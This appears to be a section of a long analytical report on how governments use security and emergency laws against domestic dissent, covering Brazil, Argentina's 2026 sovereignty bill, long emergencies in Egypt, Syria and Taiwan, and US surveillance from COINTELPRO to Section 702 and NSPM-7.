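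The old security law was little used for years, but the federal police opened inquiries under it far more often after Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, became president in 2019. In March 2021 Rio police summoned the YouTube star Felipe Neto under the law for calling Bolsonaro genocidal over his handling of the pandemic. Bolsonaro's opponents also used it. In February 2021 a Supreme Court judge cited it when he ordered the arrest of a pro-Bolsonaro congressman who had threatened the court. Because the law treated hostility to the state's institutions as a security matter, whoever controlled an institution could use it.

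Congress repealed it that year and replaced it with a list of crimes against democracy, including attempting a coup. Bolsonaro signed the new law, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him under it, along with several generals, for plotting to stay in power after losing the 2022 election.

### Argentina moves the line again

Argentina's legislators did much more to separate soldiers from policing. The National Defence Law of 1988 replaced Onganía's law and confined defence to aggression from outside the country. The Internal Security Law of early 1992 left domestic order to the police and similar forces, and allowed the army to join operations only in extreme cases such as a state of siege. Since the word "external" could still be read broadly, a 2006 decree limited it to attacks by the armed forces of another state.

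Because that last safeguard was only a decree, a president could change it alone. Mauricio Macri loosened it in 2018 and Alberto Fernández restored it in 2020. In December 2024 President Javier Milei repealed it and authorized the armed forces to respond to terrorist threats anywhere in the country. According to La Voz's *Escenario de operaciones complicado*, his government said the old rule kept soldiers from acting against armed groups that cross borders without belonging to any state. The old rule did leave that gap, but the new one depends on whether a threat has an external origin, which the government decides.

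A second decree lets the security ministry ask the armed forces to protect "strategic objectives". According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Using the armed forces for domestic security risks ‘militarization’ of social conflict*, the ministry could previously do so only under a state of siege or after a crisis committee had decided on it. A bill from the defence minister, Luis Petri, to let soldiers patrol streets and arrest terrorism suspects had failed to reach the floor of Congress that year. Opposition members of the Cámara de Diputados (2024), the lower house, proposed annulling the main decree and called the need to adapt to twenty-first-century threats a pretext.

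The government used the new powers in April 2025, when it sent troops to the northern border for eight months. The order, published in the Boletín Oficial, kept them out of towns and away from legal crossings. Petri said they could detain people they caught committing a crime, as the codes of criminal procedure allow. Vice President Victoria Villarruel, who has spent years campaigning for recognition of the guerrillas' victims, was among those uneasy about Petri's wider plans. She argued that military forces should not confront civilians, The Rio Times reported.

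Milei's next proposal is based on a real foreign dispute. In September 2026, as tension with Britain grew over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, he sent Congress a "sovereignty" bill of 133 articles. El Litoral's *Malvinas* (2026) reports that, according to legislators' analyses, only 30 to 40 per cent of it concerned the islands or sovereignty. Much of the rest would change the defence and security system. The bill includes a council of the president's closest officials, without the security minister, to coordinate defence, intelligence and internal security. *Los artículos del proyecto de ley por Malvinas* (Cappiello, 2026) adds that the bill would create disinformation offences and give military forces a role in security work.

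The bill's vaguest term is "non-kinetic external challenge", meaning a hostile act from abroad without physical force. One of El Litoral's sources warned that it could cover a cyberattack, a disinformation campaign or a protest with foreign support. The definition is broad, like the 1966 law, but the bill's drafters work under an elected government and answer to courts, which the generals could ignore.

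The evidence is mixed on the tests for a pretext. The dispute over the islands is genuine, but the government was already trying to widen the military's role in 2024. Paula Litvachky, who directs the human rights group CELS, says in Diario Lateral's *Bajo la discusión de Malvinas quieren reconfigurar el aparato de defensa* that the government is using the islands to remake the whole defence and intelligence apparatus. The armed forces are not pressing for this. De Vedia (2026), in *Escepticismo en las Fuerzas Armadas por el proyecto de Milei*, found that many officers shared the bill's general outlook but agreed that it did nothing about their small budgets, low pay and failing health scheme.

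Congress has so far delayed the bill. Under pressure in October, a senior official said the government might add a joint congressional committee to supervise the council. On 18 November, too few deputies attended for a session to begin. The government is now negotiating for another session on 16 December, and MercoPress' *Argentina's sovereignty bill returns to the lower house on December 16* (2026) reports that the parties still disagree about the chapters on foreign interference and investment.

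## Emergency rule that lasted decades in Egypt, Syria and Taiwan

The governments of Egypt, Syria and Taiwan lost territory in wars with the enemies they named, whereas the South American juntas claimed to be fighting a world war against an enemy whose army never came near them. In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. In 1949 the Chinese Communists drove the Kuomintang, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist party, off the mainland to Taiwan. All three governments ruled under emergency powers for decades, at first because, they said, the war was not over. The danger later changed in each country, so it is possible to check whether emergency rule changed with it.

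### Egypt

President Gamal Abdel Nasser issued Egypt's emergency law, Law 162, in 1958, during the country's short union with Syria as the United Arab Republic. Its preamble, translated in ICNL's *Decree 162 on the State of Emergency* (1958), cites the martial law statutes that the two territories already had. The law allowed an emergency for war or the threat of war, but also for disturbances at home, natural disasters and epidemics, so a president who declared one because of a foreign enemy did not have to end it when that enemy made peace.

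According to Human Rights Watch (2008), Egypt's government first applied its emergency law in 1967. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning, and Israeli troops had reached the Suez Canal. The two countries fought along the canal until 1970 and went to war again in 1973, so Egypt had a strong case for an emergency in those years.

Egypt's president, or an official acting for him, could detain people without charge, censor letters and newspapers, ban meetings, clear whole areas and seize property. He could also send civilians to military courts or to emergency state security courts, whose judges he chose. Defendants could not appeal, but verdicts needed the president's confirmation, and he could order a new trial instead. In 2001 an emergency court tried 52 men, most of them arrested at a party on a Nile boat, for debauchery or contempt for religion, charges unrelated to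 Israel or terrorism. It acquitted 29 of them. President Hosni Mubarak then set aside the verdicts on 50 men, including the acquittals, and prosecutors brought the case again.

After signing a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, lifted the emergency in May 1980. But that year the government also set up permanent state security courts, and in September 1981, with no emergency in force, Sadat had about 1,500 critics arrested, many of them opponents of the treaty. Islamist soldiers assassinated him on 6 October. The government immediately declared a new emergency, and Mubarak kept renewing it throughout his presidency.

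The threat was now domestic. Islamist militants fought the state through the 1990s, and in 1997 gunmen killed 58 foreign tourists at Luxor. The government said it needed the emergency law to fight terrorism and drug trafficking. By then the Interior Ministry was holding thousands of people without charge, mostly suspected Islamists, and could issue a new detention order when a judge ordered someone's release. The insurgency had largely ended by 1999, but the state of emergency continued. In 2005 Mubarak promised to replace it with a counterterrorism law, but he renewed it in 2006 and 2008. In May 2008 the government's own National Council for Human Rights, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that nothing justified another extension because Egypt was enjoying "a period of stability".

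The protesters who brought down Mubarak in February 2011 wanted the emergency law ended, and the generals who replaced him promised to do so. That September, a crowd broke into the Israeli embassy. Common Dreams' *30 Years of Emergency Law in Egypt, and Counting* (2011) reports that hundreds of police and soldiers nearby did nothing until protesters attacked the local security headquarters, and that the military council revived the law the next day. Egypt had first applied the law because of a war with Israel, and the generals now cited the embassy attack as a reason to use it against Egyptians.

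Egypt's state of emergency expired on 31 May 2012. The day before, Human Rights Watch (2012) counted at least 188 people still detained under the emergency law and at least eight cases before the emergency courts. Within days the justice minister gave military police and intelligence officers the power to arrest civilians, but a court suspended the decision later in June.

After the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, the government moved much of the emergency law into ordinary law. It declared a short state of emergency that August, when security forces killed more than 800 of Morsi's supporters at one Cairo sit-in. About ten days after the emergency lapsed in November, a protest law let the police ban demonstrations. A 2014 decree put power stations, roads and other public facilities under military protection and sent civilians accused of attacking them to military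 courts. A broad counterterrorism law followed in 2015.

President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, declared a nationwide emergency in April 2017, after bombers killed dozens of Christians on Palm Sunday. The constitution limited an emergency to three months, renewable once. According to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt*, a release on the end of this emergency, Sisi extended it every three months and parliament rubber-stamped his decisions. The government let each pair of terms run out, then declared a new emergency to restart the count. The International Commission of Jurists (2018), a human rights organization of lawyers, criticized parliament for failing to address the powers' effects on people's rights. The constitution met Rossiter's condition of a limit fixed in advance, but the limit had no effect because parliament would not enforce it.

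Sisi ended the emergency in October 2021, saying that Egypt had become stable. Within days parliament voted to make the army's role in guarding public facilities permanent. Emergency courts kept the cases they already had, and that December one of them sentenced the activist Alaa Abd el-Fattah to five years in prison for spreading false news, with no right of appeal. Ordinary courts can now impose similar sentences, so the government has little need of an emergency. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Egypt* (2026), a court for minor offences sentenced the economist Abdel Khaleq Farouk to five years for criticizing the government's economic policies.

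### Syria

Syria left the union with Egypt in 1961 and wrote its own emergency law, Decree 51, in December 1962. On 8 March 1963, officers led by the Ba'ath party seized power, and their revolutionary council declared an emergency the same day. Decree 51 allowed only the cabinet to declare an emergency, by a two-thirds vote, and required it to submit the declaration to parliament, but the officers had neither a cabinet nor a parliament. A writer in Legal Agenda, a publication on law in the Arab world, calls the result decades of "legal illegitimacy".

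Syria told international bodies that it needed the emergency because Israel occupied the Golan, according to a submission to the United Nations by the International Commission of Jurists (2011). The military danger was real, since Israeli positions were within about 60 kilometres of Damascus and the two countries had been formally at war since 1948. The occupation can explain why Syria kept a large army, but it cannot explain why the Ba'ath needed emergency powers on the day of its coup, four years before Israel took the Golan. The Golan front was also one of the quietest in the region after the disengagement agreement of 1974, although Syrian and Israeli forces fought in Lebanon in 1982.

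Syria's Decree 51 let a military governor, normally the prime minister, arrest suspects, search homes at any hour, restrict travel and meetings, read private letters, and censor or close newspapers. A Supreme State Security Court, set up in 1968, tried political cases without following normal procedure. Defendants, who included Islamists, Kurdish activists, communists and people who had insulted the president, could not appeal. As Human Rights Watch noted in 2007, Syria also kept a restrictive law on associations from its union with Egypt, so the state could have refused to let opponents organize even without an emergency.

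The government could also point to violence at home. In 1979 Islamist militants killed dozens of cadets at an artillery school in Aleppo, and in February 1982 they led an uprising in the city of Hama. The army shelled the city and killed many thousands of residents. Decree 51 did not permit this, but the emergency had removed the judges and newspapers that might have restrained the army or reported what it did.

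Syria's emergency ended in April 2011, within weeks of the first mass protests. A session chaired by the prime minister approved the change, according to JURIST's *Syria lawmakers approve bill to end 48-year state of emergency* (2011). On 21 April President Bashar al-Assad signed decrees that ended the emergency, abolished the security court and legalized peaceful protest, though protesters still needed permission from the Interior Ministry. Another decree that day, reported by the state news agency SANA (2011), assigned the questioning of suspects to the judicial police "or those commissioned to carry out its tasks". In practice this included the intelligence agencies, which could hold a suspect for up to 60 days. The next day security forces shot dead dozens of protesters.

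In July 2012, during the civil war, the Syrian government issued a counterterrorism law and created a court to apply it. TIMEP (2019), a policy institute that works on the Middle East, explains that the court did not have to follow normal trial standards, and that a September decree let the authorities seize suspects' property and ban them from travelling before any verdict. Armed groups were by then bombing Damascus, so Syria did need laws against terrorism. But prosecutors also used the law against Mazen Darwish, who ran a centre that documented arrests and killings, charging him and his colleagues with publicizing terrorist acts.

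Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. In January 2025 the rebel commanders who had overthrown him named Ahmed al-Sharaa president, dissolved the old parliament and security agencies, and suspended the emergency-era laws. A temporary constitution that March required the state to repeal those laws and cancel the counterterrorism court's unjust verdicts. It let the president declare an emergency for up to three months with his security council's approval, and extend it only with parliament's consent. But Sharaa had a large role in choosing the new parliament, so this check may be no stronger than Egypt's.

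Israel had meanwhile moved troops beyond the Golan and bombed bases across Syria, so the foreign threat once used to justify the emergency laws was growing when Syria's new rulers renounced them. But that same month, fighters allied with the government took part in massacres on the coast that killed about 1,400 people, mostly civilians from the Alawite minority.

### Taiwan

Chiang's government had two legal instruments for emergency rule. The National Assembly added the Temporary Provisions to the constitution in 1948 because of the civil war. They gave the president emergency powers and, after a 1960 amendment, allowed him unlimited terms. Martial law took effect in Taiwan on 20 May 1949, while the Kuomintang was still fighting on the mainland.

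Taiwan's government had reason to fear invasion. In October 1949 about 9,000 Communist troops landed on Kinmen, an island a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, and Chiang Kai-shek's army defeated them. In 1958 Chinese guns fired some 470,000 shells at Kinmen in six weeks. The Communists also had agents in Taiwan, including a deputy chief of the general staff, whom the government executed in 1950. Any government in this position would have had to hunt for spies.

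The Taiwan Garrison Command, a military body, censored the press and watched and prosecuted suspects. The authorities banned new parties. Because mainland voters could not take part in an election, they also kept most members of the parliament elected in the late 1940s in their seats for four decades. Military tribunals tried civilians as well. Taiwan's Transitional Justice Commission investigated the period in an inquiry that ran from 2018 to 2022. It found that Chiang could review the rulings of every military tribunal, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. In February 2021 the commission's database held 13,268 political cases, and Chiang had taken part in more than 4,000 of them, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

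By that December the commission had identified 21,257 victims of state violence, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's *State Repression Framework Outlined* (2021). The same page reports that Chiang, who had the power to review sentences, had intervened in 80 per cent of the cases in which a harsher sentence replaced the first one.

The use of martial law in Taiwan changed as the danger receded. The Diplomat (2016) divides the repression into two phases. In the first, in the 1940s and 1950s, the state targeted members and sympathizers of the Communist Party, and most of the people it executed or imprisoned were sentenced before the 1960s. In the second, it executed fewer people but continued to suppress critics, who were increasingly advocates of democracy or of independence for Taiwan. Beijing strongly opposed Taiwanese independence, so it was hard to present these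 critics as its agents.

In December 1979 the police arrested the organizers of a human rights rally in the city of Kaohsiung. According to Asia Pacific Forum, American senators, overseas scholars and the foreign press took up the case, and Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and then president, conceded public trials and sent fewer people to military courts. A military court still tried eight defendants in 1980 and sentenced them to between twelve years and life. While they awaited trial, someone murdered the mother and twin daughters of one of them, Lin Yi-hsiung. The American legal scholar Cohen writes in *Important Cases in Taiwan's Transitional Justice* that the commission could not establish who did it because the National Security Bureau had destroyed evidence.

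Chiang Ching-kuo appointed a party committee in 1986 to study political reform. That September opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party, and he let it exist although it was still illegal. The next month he told the publisher of *The Washington Post* that he intended to end martial law, and he did so in July 1987.

A National Security Act took effect at the same time. It ended military trials of civilians, but it barred most people already convicted by military courts from appealing and forbade rallies that advocated communism or independence. Harsh sedition laws remained. In April 1989 the magazine editor Cheng Nan-jung, whom prosecutors had accused of sedition for printing a draft constitution for an independent Taiwan, burned himself to death rather than submit to arrest. The Temporary Provisions ended in 1991, and legislators repealed the main sedition statute the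 same month, after students protested against new arrests. In 1992 they narrowed the criminal code so that sedition required violence or threats, and they abolished the Garrison Command.

Taiwan also moved emergency powers into ordinary law but later removed most of them. Since 2017, a transitional justice law has let the state overturn convictions, and thousands of people have been cleared, many after their deaths.

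### Did the emergency follow the danger?

Set beside changes in the foreign danger, the emergencies rise and fall at odd times.

| Change in the foreign danger | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979 | Lifted the emergency for 17 months, then kept a new one for over 30 years |
| Fighting on the Golan ended in 1974 | Syria kept its emergency for another 37 years |
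| Israel occupied more of Syria from December 2024 | Syria's new rulers suspended the emergency-era laws |
| The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 | Taiwan lifted martial law seven years later |
| China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 | Taiwan held its first direct presidential election on schedule |

Egypt's emergency rule continued after the country lost its main enemy, which counts against the claim that foreign threat sustains such rule. Taiwan's experience shows that a powerful enemy does not make emergency rule permanent. Neither case disproves the weaker claim that danger makes such rule easier to impose and defend. China had stopped shelling Kinmen at the start of 1979 and begun to talk of peaceful unification, so the danger was lower when Taiwan ended martial law than it had been in 1958, though far from over. Taiwan also kept martial law on Kinmen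 and the Matsu islands, the places closest to China, until November 1992.

Desch holds that internal danger disrupts normal government more than foreign danger does. The contrast between Egypt, which had a violent insurgency, and Taiwan, which had none in the 1980s, fits that view. But Mubarak kept the emergency for more than a decade after the insurgents had lost, and Syria's lasted almost three decades after Hama. Internal danger explains some of the renewals in both countries, but not most of them.

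The ruling party's interests explain more. Mubarak's government used military courts and detention against the Muslim Brotherhood, its largest rival, which won a fifth of the seats in parliament in 2005 even though the police obstructed many of its voters. Assad's family could not have kept power in a free election. Chiang Ching-kuo's party, the Kuomintang, had much less to lose by giving up martial law, because it could expect to win one. It had decades of fast economic growth behind it, a large membership, a great deal of property and experience in local elections since the 1950s. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong have argued that parties like this can concede democracy because they are strong. The Kuomintang won the presidential election of 1996 and lost the presidency only in 2000.

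Protest helped to end all three emergencies, but its effects depended on who controlled the army afterwards. Taiwan's opposition campaigned against martial law in the streets in 1986 and founded a party knowing that arrests might follow. Egypt's protesters removed a president but left the generals in charge, and the emergency powers returned within a few years. Syria's protesters won the repeal they had asked for, but the government kept shooting at them. A government that repeals an emergency law during a crackdown concedes the power in name, and may have no intention of giving it up.

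American pressure had some effect in Taiwan, which depended on the United States for weapons. In 1984 gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered the writer Henry Liu at his home in California, further angering members of Congress who already wanted martial law to end. But the United States had supported the Kuomintang through its worst years of repression, and the Kaohsiung campaign won open trials without ending martial law. Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid after its peace treaty with Israel, and American complaints did not end the emergency there. The peace may even have made it safer for Mubarak to keep the emergency in force, because it gave the United States a reason to value his government. The United States had almost no leverage in Syria.

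Planned reform best describes how Taiwan changed, but it does not explain why. Chiang Ching-kuo planned the order of events and had a law ready to replace martial law, whereas Mubarak promised a replacement for Egypt's emergency law in 2005 and never produced one. The difference was whether the leader wanted to give up the power, so the explanation still depends on the ruling party's prospects, foreign pressure and the leader's own choice. Chiang was ill and died in January 1988, so he may also have wanted to settle the matter while he could. One successful case is not enough to show how much each reason mattered. Taiwan's change was not unique, however, since South Korea, which also faced a hostile army, moved to free elections in 1987, the year Taiwan lifted martial law.

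The ratchet effect fits Egypt best, but a count of emergencies would miss it. Coding Egypt as free of emergency rule in 2014 would have recorded an improvement in a year when the government widened military trials. For long emergencies, it is more informative to ask how the state now treats people whom the old law would have punished. By 1993, civilians in Taiwan could openly call for independence, while in Egypt an economist who criticizes the budget can still go to prison.

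### Taiwan's soldiers and the return of military courts

Taiwan kept military courts for soldiers after 1987. In 1997 the air force executed a young airman, Chiang Kuo-ching, for the murder of a child after investigators had tortured him into confessing. That year, the Constitutional Court ruled that soldiers keep their right to a fair trial and that military justice must be independent of command. A military court acquitted Chiang in 2011.

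In July 2013 a conscript, Hung Chung-chiu, died after punishment exercises in a military detention unit. Huge crowds demonstrated in Taipei, and on 6 August the legislature moved soldiers' peacetime trials to civilian courts. The Kuomintang, which had once tried civilians in military courts, pushed the change through quickly. The Taipei Times (2013) quoted a source who said that most junior staff in the military courts learned of the plan from television.

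The Democratic Progressive Party, which grew out of the movement against martial law, wants to bring back military courts for soldiers. President Lai Ching-te announced the plan on 13 March 2025, citing Chinese espionage in the armed forces. Taiwan had prosecuted 64 people for spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022, and many of them were serving or retired soldiers. Premier Cho Jung-tai said the courts would handle offences such as rebellion, helping the enemy, leaking intelligence and disobeying orders. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a Kuomintang legislator asked whether this meant preparing for war, and that the party's chairman, Eric Chu, told Lai to apologize for having stigmatized military justice. It also noted that Kuomintang legislators had themselves proposed changes to the military trial law the year before.

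Rumours spread online that martial law was returning and that reservists who missed their training would face courts-martial. The fact-checkers 陳 and 邱, in *軍審修法掀波瀾*, asked a political scientist and a lawyer, who explained that the plan changes only which court tries a soldier for a military crime. Declaring martial law would need the approval of the cabinet and the legislature. Their account of the law is correct, and the main difference from the martial law imposed in 1949 is that the plan applies only to serving soldiers. The remaining question is whether the military courts would be independent. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense promised in its *Defense News* (2025) to address concerns about outside interference in trials through separate laws on the courts' organization and military judges' careers.

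Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense sent four bills to the cabinet on 31 July 2025, according to its *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025). The cabinet moved faster on punishments, approving amendments in December under which soldiers who declare loyalty to the enemy would face one to seven years in prison, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Weng Hsiao-ling, a Kuomintang legislator, called for a maximum of five years and warned against restricting speech too far, according to *「軍人投共」修法判7年太重？* by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網.

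Taiwan was still debating whether to restore military courts in September 2026. The commentator 鄒 (2026), in *從連長羞辱、教官連開八槍到黃姓役男案 部隊霸凌與司法真正該回答三個重要問題*, wrote that the 2013 reform had shut down a faulty system without repairing it, and that the military's legal staff had since fallen from more than 300 to a little over 100. He proposed a specialized court within the ordinary judiciary, where military experts would advise civilian judges and the defence ministry would not control the judges' appointments and promotions. This would give the government the expertise it says it lacks while leaving decisions to judges independent of the military. The opposition holds a majority in the legislature, so Lai cannot restore the military courts without votes from the Kuomintang or its allies.

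## Treating domestic dissent as directed from abroad

A government can impose harsher rules on one group of citizens without declaring a national emergency if it can show that the group works for a foreign power. Many states watch suspected foreign agents more closely than other people and punish them more severely. In Britain, for example, the National Security Act 2023 requires judges to treat a foreign power's involvement in a crime as a reason for a longer sentence.

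There are good reasons for such rules. A foreign intelligence service can give its agents money, false papers and somewhere to flee, and police who wait for a crime may learn of a spy too late. But the rules also give a government an incentive to find a foreigner behind its critics, and the accusation can reduce public sympathy for a movement, as Chow and Levin's experiments found. The American case is the best documented because official inquiries in 1975 and 1976 published much of what the FBI and the CIA had done to the civil rights and antiwar movements.

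### The FBI's search for communist influence

The FBI started COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. The Soviet Union secretly paid the party for decades, and the Bureau knew it because two of the party's couriers, the brothers Morris and Jack Childs, were FBI informants. The Bureau later extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the student left.

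The FBI continued to look for communist ties even when its own findings suggested there were few or none. The Church Committee's Senate report *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes how the FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organization, for communist connections for more than 25 years, although an FBI report in the first year had found that it tended to "steer clear of Communist activities". In another case, an FBI field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a communist sympathizer. Headquarters told it to keep looking, because "neither is there any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". Under that standard, an investigation could clear him only by finding that he opposed communism.

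The FBI had a reason to ask questions about King, because his friend Stanley Levison had helped manage the Communist Party's money in the 1950s. But the Bureau never showed that Levison passed instructions from the party to King, and its Domestic Intelligence Division at first called the communists' alleged attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". The facts did not change significantly, yet the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, later told Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important".

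From late 1963 the FBI tried to destroy King's reputation. It hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. By 1968 headquarters was justifying the campaign on the ground that King might one day abandon non-violence, and no longer cited a foreign connection.

In other COINTELPRO operations, the FBI sent anonymous letters to employers and spouses, and spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informants, which could get them beaten or killed. The Church Committee's separate study, *COINTELPRO* (1976), calls "counterintelligence" a misnomer for domestic covert action. It lists maintaining the existing social and political order among the programme's purposes, along with protecting national security and preventing violence.

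The Church Committee also examined cases in which the FBI had caught real foreign agents, and credited the bureau with preventing serious violence through informants in terrorist groups. The FBI's broad searches achieved much less. Between 1960 and 1974 it carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow.

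### Operation CHAOS

In the summer of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson pressed CIA director Richard Helms to find out whether foreigners were behind the country's riots and antiwar protests. The law that created the CIA barred it from internal security work, but Helms set up a small group to study the foreign contacts of American dissidents. The group's work became Operation CHAOS, which a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller investigated in 1975. *Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the commission's report, gives the CIA's answers to the White House.

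| Report | What the CIA found |
|---|---|
| November 1967, on the peace movement | Little evidence of foreign involvement, and none of significant foreign money |
| September 1968, "Restless Youth" | Student radicalism came from alienation at home, not from a conspiracy abroad |
| June 1969, on communist support for protest | Encouragement through propaganda and conferences, very little funding or training, no direction or control |
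| June 1970, repeated in January 1971 | No evidence that foreign governments controlled the movements or were able to direct them |

The CIA deserves some credit for telling two presidents what they did not want to hear, but it kept collecting information. Over six years, Operation CHAOS built up some 13,000 files, about 7,200 of them on American citizens, and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organizations. It sent more than 3,000 memoranda to the FBI. Little of this concerned foreign control of domestic dissent. CHAOS opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow. Because Grove Press also distributed a sexually explicit film, analysts clipped the film's reviews. One agent, whom the CIA had mix with the American left to prepare him for work abroad, became an adviser to a congressional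 campaign and reported on what went on behind the scenes.

The search continued partly because the White House treated each negative answer as a sign of poor coverage. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Richard Nixon, wrote that earlier reports suggested the CIA's sources were inadequate, and asked what gaps remained and how to fill them. The CIA added staff and recruited its own agents, hoping to prove its negative conclusion right. Later, a lull in guerrilla attacks similarly failed to reassure Argentina's officers.

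Investigating whether foreigners influenced the protesters also drew the CIA into American politics. The Rockefeller Commission observed that nobody could answer that question without finding out who the protesters were and whom they knew. Some collection was therefore reasonable, and the commission judged the declared mission proper. But it found that the CIA had gathered far more information than the question required, and that some of its work inside the United States was unlawful.

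Helms kept the group running CHAOS outside the normal chain of command, in a vaulted basement, and its staff hid its files from the CIA's own inspectors, so few people could see what it was doing. Some officers still objected. One division wanted "nothing to do" with CHAOS, and in 1971 a group of middle managers questioned its propriety in writing. A December 1972 memorandum recorded Helms's view that the operation could not stop just because some members of the CIA disliked it. CHAOS ended in March 1974, after the United States had left Vietnam and the protests had faded.

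Huston later told the Church Committee that the danger was that officials would move from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

### The Keith case and the foreign exception

The courts dealt with part of the problem while CHAOS was still running. In 1968 a bomb damaged a CIA recruiting office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and prosecutors charged three members of the White Panthers, a radical group. The government had recorded one of them, Lawrence Plamondon, on a wiretap without a warrant. Attorney General John Mitchell argued that the president could order such wiretaps to protect the country from domestic subversion. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to hand over the recordings. The government challenged his order up to the Supreme Court, whose 1972 decision is known as *Keith* after the judge.

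All eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Constitution required a judge's approval before the government eavesdropped on citizens in the name of domestic security, because officials who decide alone may mistake dissent for danger. But the ruling applied only to domestic organizations, which Powell defined as groups of citizens with "no significant connection with a foreign power". He expressly left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. The Court did not define a significant connection, so an official who believed a group had one could still argue that he needed no warrant.

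Congress narrowed that gap in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A special court must now find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A citizen generally counts as an agent if they knowingly spy for a foreign power, take part in sabotage or international terrorism on its behalf, or knowingly help someone who does. A judge may not find that a citizen is an agent solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Under this definition, the NAACP's supposed communist links would not have justified a wiretap.

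The weakness of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is that the judge hears only the government's side, and most targets never learn of the order. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four FISA orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with Russia. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had described some of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers to the CIA, a fact that made those contacts look much less suspicious. The department later conceded that at least two of the orders were invalid. Republicans who had shown little interest in surveillance abuses became some of FISA's sharpest critics.

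### Section 702 and Americans' messages

In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. This included their messages with Americans, even Americans who were not anyone's agent, and the FBI could search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant.

A court opinion released in 2023 gave examples of how the FBI had searched communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. FBI staff searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the murder of George Floyd, and for suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department decided that only eight of the names and other identifiers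 had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify the search.

Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but supporters and critics disagree about whether the figures since then show an improvement, according to CyberScoop (2026). An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a tied House vote in 2024. Courts are divided on whether the Constitution already requires one. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that a federal appeals court gave some support to the view that it does in 2019 and a trial judge followed in 2024, while the FISA court has rejected that view.

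The case against requiring a warrant is practical. An analysis from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a warrant requirement would make intelligence work harder or even impossible, and according to Michigan Public (2026) the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows how useful the collection is, but it is much weaker evidence that searching the collected data for Americans is useful. A warrant rule would affect those searches and leave the collection unchanged.

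Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democrats had withdrawn support after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran housing finance, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders still allow collection until 17 March 2027. After that, the Congressional Research Service expects the government to need an individual court order for most targets. Two Republican committee chairmen have already asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

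In November the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the lapsed surveillance power before the newly elected Democratic majorities take their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. Security powers rarely expire because Congress fails to act, as this one did, but the court orders have so far spared the agencies most of the effect.

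### The 2025 memorandum on political violence

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the directive NSPM-7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It orders the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of FBI agents and other officers, to investigate people who commit political violence and those who recruit, fund or organize them.

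The administration's case starts from real attacks. Trump cited Kirk's murder, the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024, a plot to kill a Supreme Court justice, two attempts on his own life and a shooting at an immigration office in Dallas the day before. He argued that such violence "does not emerge organically" and that the police must reach the networks and money behind it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) presents this as a plan to stop organized violence at every stage. Investigators approach organized crime the same way, which makes sense where an organization exists.

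One clause directs the task forces to investigate non-governmental organizations and certain Americans that break the Foreign Agents Registration Act or launder money by supporting groups whose activities "support or encourage domestic terrorism". The 1938 act requires people who do political work for foreigners to disclose it. The clause covers Americans who live abroad or have "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks".

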